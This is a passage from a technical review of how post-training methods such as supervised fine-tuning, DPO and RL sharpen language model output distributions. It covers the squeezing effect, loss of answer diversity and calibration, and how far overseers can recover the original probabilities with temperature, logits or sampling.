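Data also shape the reference model, which is usually produced by supervised fine-tuning. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies a model that already represents an old and a new behavior perfectly and only has to learn how often to show each. If the fine-tuning data contain only the new behavior, and the two don't overlap, the loss includes the term $\log \frac{1}{1-w}$, where $w$ is the weight on the old behavior. This term is smallest at $w = 0$, so training removes the old behavior completely. Mixing old examples into the data prevents this. Real models show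 a less extreme version of the same effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower the variety of a model's outputs toward the target's, depending on the model and dataset. Behavior missing from the fine-tuning examples is therefore already less likely before preference tuning begins.

### What a downward push does to the other answers

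The formula for $\pi^*$ describes where training should end, but real training may not get there. DPO is meant to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) reports that running it for too long makes even the preferred answers less likely. The paper attributes this to the squeezing effect, which follows from how a softmax responds when training pushes an answer's probability down.

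To make answer $k$ less likely, training takes a step against the gradient of its log-probability. With a step of size η, the logits change by

$$\Delta z_k = -\eta\,(1 - p_k), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \quad \text{for every other answer } i$$

The logit of $k$ falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its answer's current probability, so the most likely of the other answers gets the largest increase. Suppose η = 1 and the step pushes down D, the least likely answer. The logits of A, B and C rise by 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10, while D's falls by 0.95. The table shows the resulting probabilities, and the probabilities if the step pushes down A instead.

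| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.708 | 0.454 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.362 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.072 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.059 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.49 | 1.18 | 1.66 |

Pushing D down also lowered the probabilities of B and C, although nobody had marked them as bad. Their logits rose, but A's rose by more, and the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. D's probability fell by less than 0.04, and A's rose by almost 0.11.

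The imbalance gets worse as the distribution gets sharper. In the cubed distribution, D has a probability of only 0.0005, so it can lose almost nothing. The same push still raises A from 0.928 to 0.969 and cuts B from 0.067 to 0.030, so nearly all of A's gain comes from B and C. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces this effect in a softmax model with no neural network, so the effect does not depend on anything specific to language.

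DPO pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down. If both answers were options in a single softmax and the pushes were equally strong, their effects on the other logits would cancel. But real answers are many tokens long, and once the two diverge, the contexts along the rejected answer receive only the downward push. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), reports that the log-probabilities of both answers fall during DPO training, and that the squeezing of probability onto the most likely tokens makes models more prone to repeating themselves.

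The last column of the table shows why the source of the rejected answers matters. Pushing down a likely answer spreads probability out and raises entropy. DPO often uses a fixed collection of answers, including some the model would hardly ever produce, and squeezing is strongest when training pushes those down. Rejected answers sampled from the model itself tend to be more likely, which reduces squeezing, according to the thesis.

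### Right-or-wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has no raters, so typicality bias cannot enter through their judgments. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose A and C are both right, perhaps as two valid solutions to one problem. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the probability of each by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to B and D, which nearly disappear. A ends up at 0.857 and C at 0.143, the same six-to-one ratio as before. Removing the wrong answers lowers the entropy from 1.49 bits to 0.59.

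Gradient steps go further. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, without a KL penalty, each logit changes by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i\, (r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward, 0.70 at the start. A's logit rises by 0.18 and C's by only 0.03, because A is six times as likely. After one step of size 1, C has *fallen* from 0.100 to 0.095 even though it is right. If one continues in very small steps until 98.6 percent of answers are right, A stands at 0.963 and C at 0.023, with an entropy of 0.28 bits. Continuing indefinitely drives C toward zero. Nothing in the reward calls for this, since any mixture of A and C earns full marks. A KL penalty would eventually pull the two back to six to one, but with a small β the pull is weak, and training may stop long before it takes effect.

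Sampling puts C at a further disadvantage. Real training estimates the gradient from a handful of attempts, and in a batch of eight, C is absent 43 percent of the time, so the update can't reward it. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that, in general, correct answers that were already likely both appear in the batch more often and receive larger updates.

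The entropy curve in *DeReason* drops steeply at first and then levels off. One would expect this shape from such updates, because they are large while right and wrong answers are both common, and they shrink as the success rate rises. The curve alone cannot show how much of the lost entropy came from mistakes and how much came from valid alternatives such as C.

Researchers disagree about how much penalizing wrong answers contributes to sharpening. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes sharpening to squeezing, in which lowering the probability of an error shifts most of that probability to the dominant line of reasoning and very little to valid but rarer ones. Ren's thesis finds some support for this in GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each attempt against the average of its group. On most questions, a single update raised the model's confidence in right answers more when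 the researchers left out the wrong answers. One reason is that GRPO penalizes the many correct steps in wrong answers along with the errors. But leaving out wrong answers throughout training lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8, so developers have a reason to include them.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues helps separate the effect of optimization from that of the objective. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both, across a range of β values. With these equal rewards, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favored, but the optimal policy would have kept the base model's ratio between the two numbers, leaving some probability on 2. The objective also cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, because they reversed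 the base model's preference. When the researchers adjusted the rewards to offset that preference, many runs kept both numbers at nearly equal probability, so the model could produce both.

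## Is the lost information destroyed or only harder to read?

Tuning can stretch the gaps between the log-probabilities of a model's answers, change how the answers rank, or make some answers so unlikely that they practically never appear. An overseer who knows how far the gaps were stretched can undo the stretch completely. To restore the original ranking, they need information from outside the tuned model. Whether they can find a very unlikely answer depends on which of the model's numbers they can read.

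### Stretched gaps

A temperature of 3 exactly undoes the cubing in the four-answer example, but an overseer has to know the exponent to choose that temperature. The overseer can't work out the exponent from the tuned model's logits alone, because a model could have been that sharp from the start. They also need one fact about the original distribution, such as its entropy of 1.49 bits.

Real tuning would have to meet a strict condition for this to work. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* proves, temperature divides the logarithm of every ratio between two probabilities by the same number:

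$$\log \frac{q_T(a)}{q_T(b)} = \frac{1}{T} \log \frac{q(a)}{q(b)}$$

Sampling from the tuned distribution $q$ at temperature $T$ gives a distribution $q_T$ in which the log-ratio between any two answers' probabilities is divided by $T$. A temperature can therefore restore the original distribution only if tuning multiplied all these log-ratios by the same factor. If tuning tripled the log-ratio between A and B but left those among B, C and D unchanged, the answers would stay in the same order, but any temperature that restored the first log-ratio would distort the others.

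### A new order

Suppose that tuning favors B by a reward gap of 0.2, with β = 0.1. The optimum of the penalized objective then multiplies B's weight by $e^2$, about 7.4.

| Answer | Base model | Tuned toward B | Tuned, at temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.231 | 0.277 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.711 | 0.586 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.084 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.49 | 1.13 | 1.49 |

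A temperature of 1.5 brings the entropy back to 1.49 bits, but B is still the most likely answer. No temperature can make A the most likely again, because temperature never changes the sign of a log-ratio.

An overseer who knew the reward and β could recover the original proportions by dividing B's weight by 7.4, and one who had the base model could read the original probabilities directly. The tuned distribution alone doesn't identify the original, because any original that gave all four answers some probability could have produced it under some reward. But A is still 12 times as likely as D, so an overseer who knows only that those two earned the same reward can recover their original ratio. These calculations assume that training reached its optimum. If it stopped early or otherwise missed the optimum, even an overseer who knows the exact reward needs the base model.

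Fine-tuning on new examples can also make a whole behavior rare without changing its details. In the idealized model of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, the old behavior's weight falls toward zero, but the relative probabilities of its outputs stay the same as long as the old and new behaviors have separate parameters. An overseer who could get such a model to begin the old behavior would find the rest intact. Real networks use the same parameters for many behaviors, so fine-tuning probably changes the old behavior somewhat too.

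### What each overseer can read

A softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but rounding can. Raising the four-answer distribution to the seventh power leaves D with a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. Half precision, a common 16-bit number format, rounds that to zero, and no temperature can turn a zero back into 0.05. The same format can store the logits, which are 17.4 for A and 0 for D. An overseer can therefore undo the seventh power from saved logits but not from the rounded probabilities alone.

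Suppose a provider returns log-probabilities for the two most likely tokens. After cubing, the overseer sees −0.07 for A and −2.70 for B. Someone who knows the exponent can work out that A was originally 2.4 times as likely as B. But to find A's original probability, they also need to know how the remaining 0.5 percent is divided. If C and D are the only other answers, A's original probability was between 0.59 and 0.63. If the 0.5 percent could be spread over 50,000 other tokens, A's original probability could have been anywhere between 0.004 and 0.63, because taking the cube root greatly enlarges small probabilities.

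An overseer who has only samples needs $1/p$ of them on average to see an answer with probability $p$. Cubing raises that average from 10 samples to about 233 for C, and from 20 to about 1,860 for D. Even 1,860 samples would miss D 37 percent of the time, and the overseer would need about 5,600 for a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

| Overseer sees | After cubing | After tuning toward B |
|---|---|---|
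| All logits | The original, at temperature 3 | Exact tuned probabilities, but not the original ones |
| Two highest log-probabilities | A and B; C and D only as a joint 0.5 percent | B and A; C and D only as a joint 5.8 percent |
| Samples at temperature 1 | C after about 233 samples, D after about 1,860 | C after about 26 samples, D after about 52 |

No temperature setting can recover the original distribution from the reordered one, but drawing D takes far fewer samples from the reordered distribution than from the cubed one. An auditor searching for a dangerous answer mostly cares how rare that answer has become, while measuring how unsure the base model was requires the original proportions.

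If the provider lets users set the temperature, finding a rare answer like D takes far fewer samples. At a temperature of 2, D appears in the cubed distribution about once in 57 samples, and at 3 it appears once in 20, as in the base model. This works reliably only when each answer is a single token. With longer answers, a higher temperature at each token can even reduce the variety of whole answers, as in Mattei and Loureiro's counterexample.

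### Raising the temperature of real models

If tuning only stretched the gaps between token scores, a higher temperature should bring back the lost variety. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) varied the temperature of tuned Llama 3.1 models from 0.2 to 2 on programming-contest problems. It measured coverage by how much the chance of solving a problem rose when a model had 100 attempts instead of one. As the temperature went up, coverage rose little or not at all, and eventually fell.

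Their explanation is that very few tokens are acceptable at most points in a program. They estimate that less than 0.1 percent of the vocabulary accounts for 90 percent of the probability at a typical position. A higher temperature raises the probability of valid alternatives, but also of tens of thousands of tokens that would break the program. If each token of a 500-token program has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking it, 61 percent of programs avoid such an error; at 1 percent, fewer than 1 in 100 do. Raising the temperature can therefore fail to recover variety even when the valid alternatives are still in the distribution. The contest results don't show how much variety tuning had removed, because Verine and colleagues did not run the base versions on those problems.

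Matching a model's entropy to a target is much easier. According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an entropy of 0.47 on a set of competition problems, and a version trained with reinforcement learning had 0.22, both at a temperature of 0.6. Raising the trained model's temperature to 0.9 brought its entropy up to the original model's. But as in the example with B on top, distributions with equal entropy can have different probabilities. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that at a temperature of about 1.9, an OLMo model had the same entropy as its training data but a different distribution.

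Two other experiments found that raising the temperature restored little variety, but neither raised it far enough to show that temperature cannot restore it. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had models answer the World Values Survey in the role of people from twelve countries. For a 70-billion-parameter model tuned with DPO on survey data, going from a temperature of 0 to 1 changed 3.7 percent of the answers and raised the ratio of their spread to that of human answers from 0.50 to 0.51. A smaller model's ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65. Ziaei concludes that temperature does not recover the lost spread, but did not test temperatures above 1, which would undo sharpening. Mixing in an unaligned prior recovered more of the spread, raising the larger model's ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 on a held-out set of questions and answers.

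*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) did test temperatures above 1, using a Qwen model that chose moves in games. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 increased the entropy of its moves by 0.48 before supervised fine-tuning, but by only about 0.06 after it. The paper concludes that temperature alone cannot restore the variety, but the small increase doesn't establish this. The four-answer distribution raised to the tenth power would also barely change between 0.8 and 1.3, and a temperature of 10 would still restore it exactly.

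Changing the temperature cannot change how a model ranks likely text, so a better test is whether tuning has changed that ranking. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions tuned by RLHF. The tuned models were worse at predicting the next token in all nine text collections, including chat data close to what they had been tuned on. They were also worse at ranking likely continuations. Even when the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each collection, the tuned ones did not catch up. These are older models, but the result suggests that RLHF did more than widen the gaps between probabilities.

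Li and colleagues also found that the width of the distribution depends on the text the model is continuing. When tuned models continued their own text, they gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. On text written by people, the tuned models were about as uncertain as the base models, or slightly more so. An overseer who reads probabilities only on the model's own answers will therefore see the distribution at its narrowest. Human-written text produces a broader distribution, though a less accurate one than the base model's.

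*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes Selective Layer Restoration, a method that returns some of a tuned model's layers to their pre-trained weights. This increased the variety of correct answers, and the advantage persisted when the researchers raised the temperature. So restoring layers added variety that raising the temperature did not, at least at the temperatures they tried.

### Predicting text and choosing an answer

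Even if an overseer recovers a probability of 0.60 for answer A, the meaning of that number depends on the model. In a base model, it estimates how often A would follow the question in text like the training data. A tuned model has learned to give answers that earn a reward, so its probability for A is how often it gives that answer.

Suppose 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 are also the chances that each answer is right. A model that samples in those proportions is right $0.60^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.05^2$ of the time, or 43.5 percent. A model that always outputs A is right 60 percent of the time. A reward for right answers therefore favors a probability of 1 on A, although A is no more likely to be right than before. The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining, by contrast, is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets the best expected score by matching its probabilities to the true frequencies.

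Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, use a biased coin to show that even a base model's probability may not be the one an overseer wants. A model that completes text will say "heads" as often as similar text does, which can differ from how often the coin lands heads. A model that tries to predict the next toss correctly should always say "heads" if that side is more likely. Neither model's probability of saying "heads" gives the coin's actual bias. Text can also misrepresent ordinary facts. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Wagner and Abend argue that an overseer without a separately trained probability estimator should ask the model to state the probability in its answer.

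The same question came up in 2023, when OpenAI published a chart of GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. Damien Laird, who writes about forecasting, at first took it to mean that post-training had made GPT-4 a much worse forecaster. He credits forum comments by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with clearing up the confusion. If a model estimates an 80 percent chance that the answer is A, a user generally wants it to answer A every time, or better still "probably A", rather than B in one conversation out of five. A tuned model that must answer yes or no will give the more likely answer every time. This looks like bad calibration on the chart because the chart uses the probability that the model gives an answer, which can differ from the probability it assigns to that answer being correct.

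Another commenter objected that the answer to a bare yes-or-no question depends only on the facts, so the two probabilities would match if RLHF worked as a proper scoring rule on such questions. The commenter considered the mismatch a weakness of RLHF. The respondent conceded that RLHF probably isn't a proper scoring rule, because a learned reward model is poor at fine quantitative trade-offs. One reader also pointed out that the tuned model in the chart was much better calibrated between 10 and 40 percent than between 60 and 90, which Christiano's account didn't explain.

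The objector allowed that an overseer might still get calibrated probabilities by asking the model for them, but would have preferred logits that training directly rewards for calibration. A stated probability is an answer the model chooses, so if raters like confident replies, a tuned model may learn to say "90 percent" when 60 would be accurate. An overseer can detect this only by checking many such statements against what turns out to be true.

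## Does a tuned model's probability still show how unsure it is?

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found a problem in Anthropic's models similar to the one OpenAI later showed in GPT-4's calibration chart. They asked multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so each answer was a single token with an easily read probability. Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated in this format, especially the larger ones. Models tuned with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations.

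Since one temperature worked for all three, RLHF had probably stretched most gaps between log-probabilities by a similar factor. But this was only a quick experiment, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) charts GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The expected calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. The chart covers the probabilities of all four options, so it also tests the small probabilities that matter to an auditor. It doesn't show whether a different temperature would have undone the increase.

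The pattern holds in open models too. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on seven tasks. Averaged over the tasks, every tuned model had a higher calibration error than its pre-trained counterpart. In larger models, the accuracy gap between the two shrank or reversed, but the calibration gap remained.

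Some of the rise in confidence comes from the model learning to answer with a letter. A base model given a bare multiple-choice question often begins its reply with something else. If it begins with a letter 20 percent of the time, and picks A in 60 percent of those cases, the probability of A as the next token is only 0.12. He et al. call doubt about how to begin the reply "format uncertainty" and doubt about which option is right "answer uncertainty". Ideally, tuning would remove only the format uncertainty, raising the probability of A to 0.60. In the models they examined, both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning also changed the answer uncertainty, and confidence rose whether or not accuracy did.

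They then showed that the two can be separated. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether two questions were duplicates, with answers in the form "(A)". When the training loss covered only the opening bracket, the model was about as well calibrated on MMLU as the pre-trained model with examples in its prompt. When the loss covered the letter, the model became overconfident.

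He et al. also tried the 2.5 temperature on Llama-2-Chat 70B. It was a strong baseline, but the best temperature differed widely between tasks, so an overseer can't safely take a temperature from one benchmark and apply it to a different kind of question. Fitting the temperature to one to five labeled examples per task left some tasks worse calibrated than with no correction.

### Overconfidence and lost ranking

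A monitor that sends a model's least confident answers to a person can work even if the model is overconfident, as long as the threshold is high enough and the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The usual measure of this is the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

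Suppose a model answers 200 questions with two options each, and gets 90 of the 100 easy ones and 60 of the 100 hard ones right. The table shows how different kinds of tuning could change the model's confidence if its answers stayed the same.

| | Confidence, easy | Confidence, hard | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Log-ratios tripled | 0.999 | 0.771 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
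| Equal confidence everywhere | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Order reversed | 0.771 | 0.999 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

In the second row, a temperature of 3 restores the original confidences. In the third row, a temperature of about 2.7 lowers every confidence to 0.75, which is the model's overall accuracy, so the calibration error drops to zero. But the AUC stays at 0.50, so the confidences still give the monitor no help in choosing which answers to send for review. A successful temperature correction therefore doesn't show that the confidences still help separate right answers from wrong ones.

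With more than two options, multiplying all the logits by the same factor can change which questions the model appears most confident about. Suppose one question has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.45 for its top answer and 0.1375 for each of four others. The model starts out more confident on the first. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the first question's top probability to only 0.52, because the runner-up is so close, but raises the second's to 0.90. An overseer with the logits can reverse this, but one who sees only the top probability can't.

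A predictor can also rank questions well but be poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier on top of a language model to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. After training only on trivia questions, it ranked arithmetic problems very well, with an AUC of 0.928. But its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.194, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50 percent. Training on several tasks, including arithmetic, improved the AUC to 0.987 and the Brier score to 0.042.

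### Confidence in a meaning

Letters are a convenient special case. In an open-ended answer, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning, and the probability of neither is the model's confidence in Paris. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, add up the probabilities of all texts that share a meaning:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

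Here $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of the text $z$ as an answer to question $x$, and $B$ assigns each text a meaning $k$. The model's semantic confidence is the largest of the $\pi_x(k)$. A model is semantically calibrated if its most likely meaning is right 70 percent of the time among all questions on which this confidence is 0.70, and likewise for every other level.

The Apple team estimated the confidence by drawing 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouping them by meaning, using either string matching or a second language model. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.06.

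### Why pretraining might calibrate meanings

Developers don't train base models to be calibrated about meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration appears anyway, because a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its pretraining loss. Consider the questions on which a model has a semantic confidence of $c$ but an accuracy of $a$. Multiplying the probability of every text in the most likely group by $e^{\tau}$, then rescaling, changes the average loss by

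$$\Delta L(\tau) = -a\tau + \log\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right)$$

The slope at $\tau = 0$ is confidence minus accuracy, $c - a$, so a small adjustment helps unless the two are equal. With a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60, the best factor is 0.64, which lowers the confidence to 0.60 and reduces the loss by 0.033 bits per answer.

The team proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. They also proved that if such adjustments can reduce a model's loss only slightly, its calibration error is small.

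The rest of the argument is conjecture backed by weaker proofs. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, which mathematicians have proved only in a related, simpler form. It also assumes that these adjustments are easy to learn. To make all Paris answers less likely, a model has to change its probabilities from the first token on, so before writing anything it needs an estimate of how likely it is to answer Paris. The team proved that a small circuit could make the adjustment given such estimates as inputs, but not that training would produce the circuit. The adjustment also lowers the loss on a whole answer by only 0.033 bits, so training would favor it only weakly, and the argument depends mostly on the experiments.

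### Base and tuned models compared

Three predictions follow. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may break calibration because they don't use the cross-entropy loss the argument depends on. Chain-of-thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering, may break calibration even in a base model, because the model often can't predict what answer its reasoning will lead to.

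Nakkiran and colleagues tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in more than 650 evaluations. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition level), and the factual questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five examples and asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for the mathematics problems, written-out reasoning.

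Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Many tuned models were overconfident. These are the calibration errors for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct, using a smoothed version of the expected calibration error:

| Model and answer style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
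| Base, full sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, with reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Tuned, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Tuned, full sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Tuned, with reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error above 0.9 requires a model to be almost certain and almost always wrong. Such an extreme result suggests that the format of the short answers, or the way the experiment extracted them, contributed to the error. But the full-sentence figures are also very high, which fits the prediction that tuning can break calibration.

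When the models reasoned before answering, the tuned ones were better calibrated than the base ones. Base models that reason tend to be underconfident, especially on GSM8K, where several attempts may go wrong in different ways while the most common answer is still right. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer on every question, the most common answer is always right, but the confidence is only 0.60, so the calibration error is 0.40. Sharpening reduces this error by raising the confidence. Tuning doesn't always worsen calibration on direct answers either. On OpenMathInstruct, Ministral 8B Instruct, a tuned model from Mistral, had calibration errors of 0.020 and 0.017 in two of the three answer styles.

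To test the proposed mechanism, the team also trained small adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how often each model would arrive at each final answer. Models whose answers the adapters predicted accurately tended to be well calibrated. The largest errors came from models that reasoned and from the smallest model when it answered in full sentences.

It is less clear whether supervised fine-tuning damages calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a Mistral base model with a fine-tuned version and one that had also gone through DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. The 2025 abstract accordingly says that "RL instruction-tuning" breaks calibration. The abstract of the version presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning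 conference, instead attributes the problem to "instruction-tuning procedures". This wording fits DPO better, because DPO doesn't use reinforcement learning, but it also seems to include supervised fine-tuning, and the Mistral comparison offers little support for that.

He et al. did find that supervised fine-tuning made models more confident regardless of accuracy. The two results are compatible because cross-entropy favors calibration only on data like the training data. Fine-tuning a model to spot duplicate questions therefore does not push it to stay calibrated on a general exam.

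The theory is also of limited use to an auditor because it covers only the most likely meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect the whole distribution to be calibrated, because the model would have to learn far too many adjustments. A base model's 0.60 for A, its most likely answer, may be accurate even if its 0.05 for D is not.

*Semantic Calibration of LLMs Through the Lens of Temperature Scaling* compares several ways of applying temperature on question-answering datasets and reports that it can also improve the calibration of a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers. But an overseer who sees only text has to draw new samples for each temperature they try.

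### Before, during and after reasoning

A model that reasons at length produces thousands of token distributions, and its confidence may be informative at some points but not at others. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, tested this with three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through general post-training. All three were trained on the same mix of mathematics problems. The first imitated correct solutions written by a larger model (supervised fine-tuning). The second got rewards for correct final answers (reinforcement learning). The third wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's token probabilities on them (on-policy distillation).

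Their confidence score is the average negative log-probability of the $k$ most likely next tokens. A narrow distribution scores high because the runners-up are very unlikely, and the less likely a token is, the more it adds to the average. With $k = 4$, the four-answer distribution scores 1.80 before cubing and 3.94 after. The score depends more on how unlikely the alternatives are than on the probability of the top token.

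Li and colleagues tested whether the score for the first token, before the model had reasoned, could predict which problems it would solve by majority vote over its sampled solutions. They also tested whether, after the model had reasoned, a vote among only the tenth of solutions in which it was most confident was more accurate than a vote among all of them. The figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

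| Training | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote (%) | Accuracy, most confident tenth votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

When confidence was measured before reasoning, the distilled model's gave the best signal. The model trained with reinforcement learning had an AUC below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, so it was on average more confident about the problems it would fail. On MATH500, the largest of the four, its AUC was 0.255. Reversing the score would give 0.745, slightly better than the distilled model's 0.734. The score is therefore still informative, but changing the temperature can't reverse it, and an overseer would need labeled problems to detect the reversal. The reversal may occur because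 the first-token score mostly reflects how fixed the model's opening words are, which is closer to uncertainty about format than about the answer.

Li and colleagues stopped reasoning attempts when the model's confidence over a window of recent tokens fell below a threshold, and left those attempts out of the final count. They conclude that this confidence signal works best after supervised fine-tuning. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 18.8 to 26.9 percent when the rule cut tokens to 30 percent of the full budget. The distilled model did nearly as well, rising from 20.8 to 26.5 percent on the same problems, and it gained more than the fine-tuned model on MATH500. The model trained with reinforcement learning did best at half the budget, with 25.1 percent, and fell to 22.9 percent when the rule cut more.

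After reasoning, only reinforcement learning produced confidence scores that were clearly useful for ranking solutions. On AIME 2024, the reinforcement-learning model's right and wrong solutions started with almost the same confidence, then separated as the model settled on an approach. In the distilled model, the order reversed partway through, and wrong solutions ended with higher confidence than right ones. Measuring confidence over only the last 40 percent of each solution, then taking a vote among the most confident 5 percent of solutions, raised the reinforcement-learning model's average accuracy to 63.5 percent.

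These results cover only mathematics and one 7-billion-parameter model. About half of the reinforcement-learning model's gain in the table comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so a difference of three or four problems accounts for that half. The reversal before reasoning is better supported because it also appears on the 500 problems of MATH500. An overseer who plans to rely on a reasoning model's confidence should check it at the point where they will read it, because a good result at the end of reasoning is little evidence of a good result at the beginning.

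### Confidence stated in words

He et al. cite earlier work in which, with suitable prompts, tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. They also cite a comparison in which agreement among sampled answers generally did better than stated confidence.

RLHF can still teach a model to overstate its confidence. Further training could make its stated confidence more accurate without changing how much its sampled answers vary.

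Kadavath and colleagues showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and read the probability the model gave to "true". Without worked examples in the prompt, their base models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, typically near 50 percent. With examples, the probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and the largest model's answers were far more likely to be right when it gave "true" a probability above 50 percent.

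Showing the model several of its own sampled answers before the question helped further, mainly on tasks with short answers. Sharpening may weaken this technique by leaving the model fewer alternatives to compare. Five samples from the original four-answer distribution are all A about 8 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent after cubing.

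## Do the alternative answers survive?

An auditor who samples a tuned model repeatedly will see its alternative answers only if they are still likely enough to appear after tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures how much variety the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model loses at each stage of post-training. It compares 13 released versions on 15 tasks, ranging from arithmetic and programming to stories and contested social questions, using 16 sampled answers per prompt.

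One version is the base model. Three belong to the Think line, which went through supervised fine-tuning on 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two teacher models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Three belong to the Instruct line, which went through the same stages with broader data and no reasoning text. The other six went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The main measure is semantic diversity. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the score is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of pairs of answers to the same prompt. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the 15 tasks.

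| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93 |

By a related measure, 16 answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 distinct answers, while 16 from the finished model in either line amounted to about 1.8.

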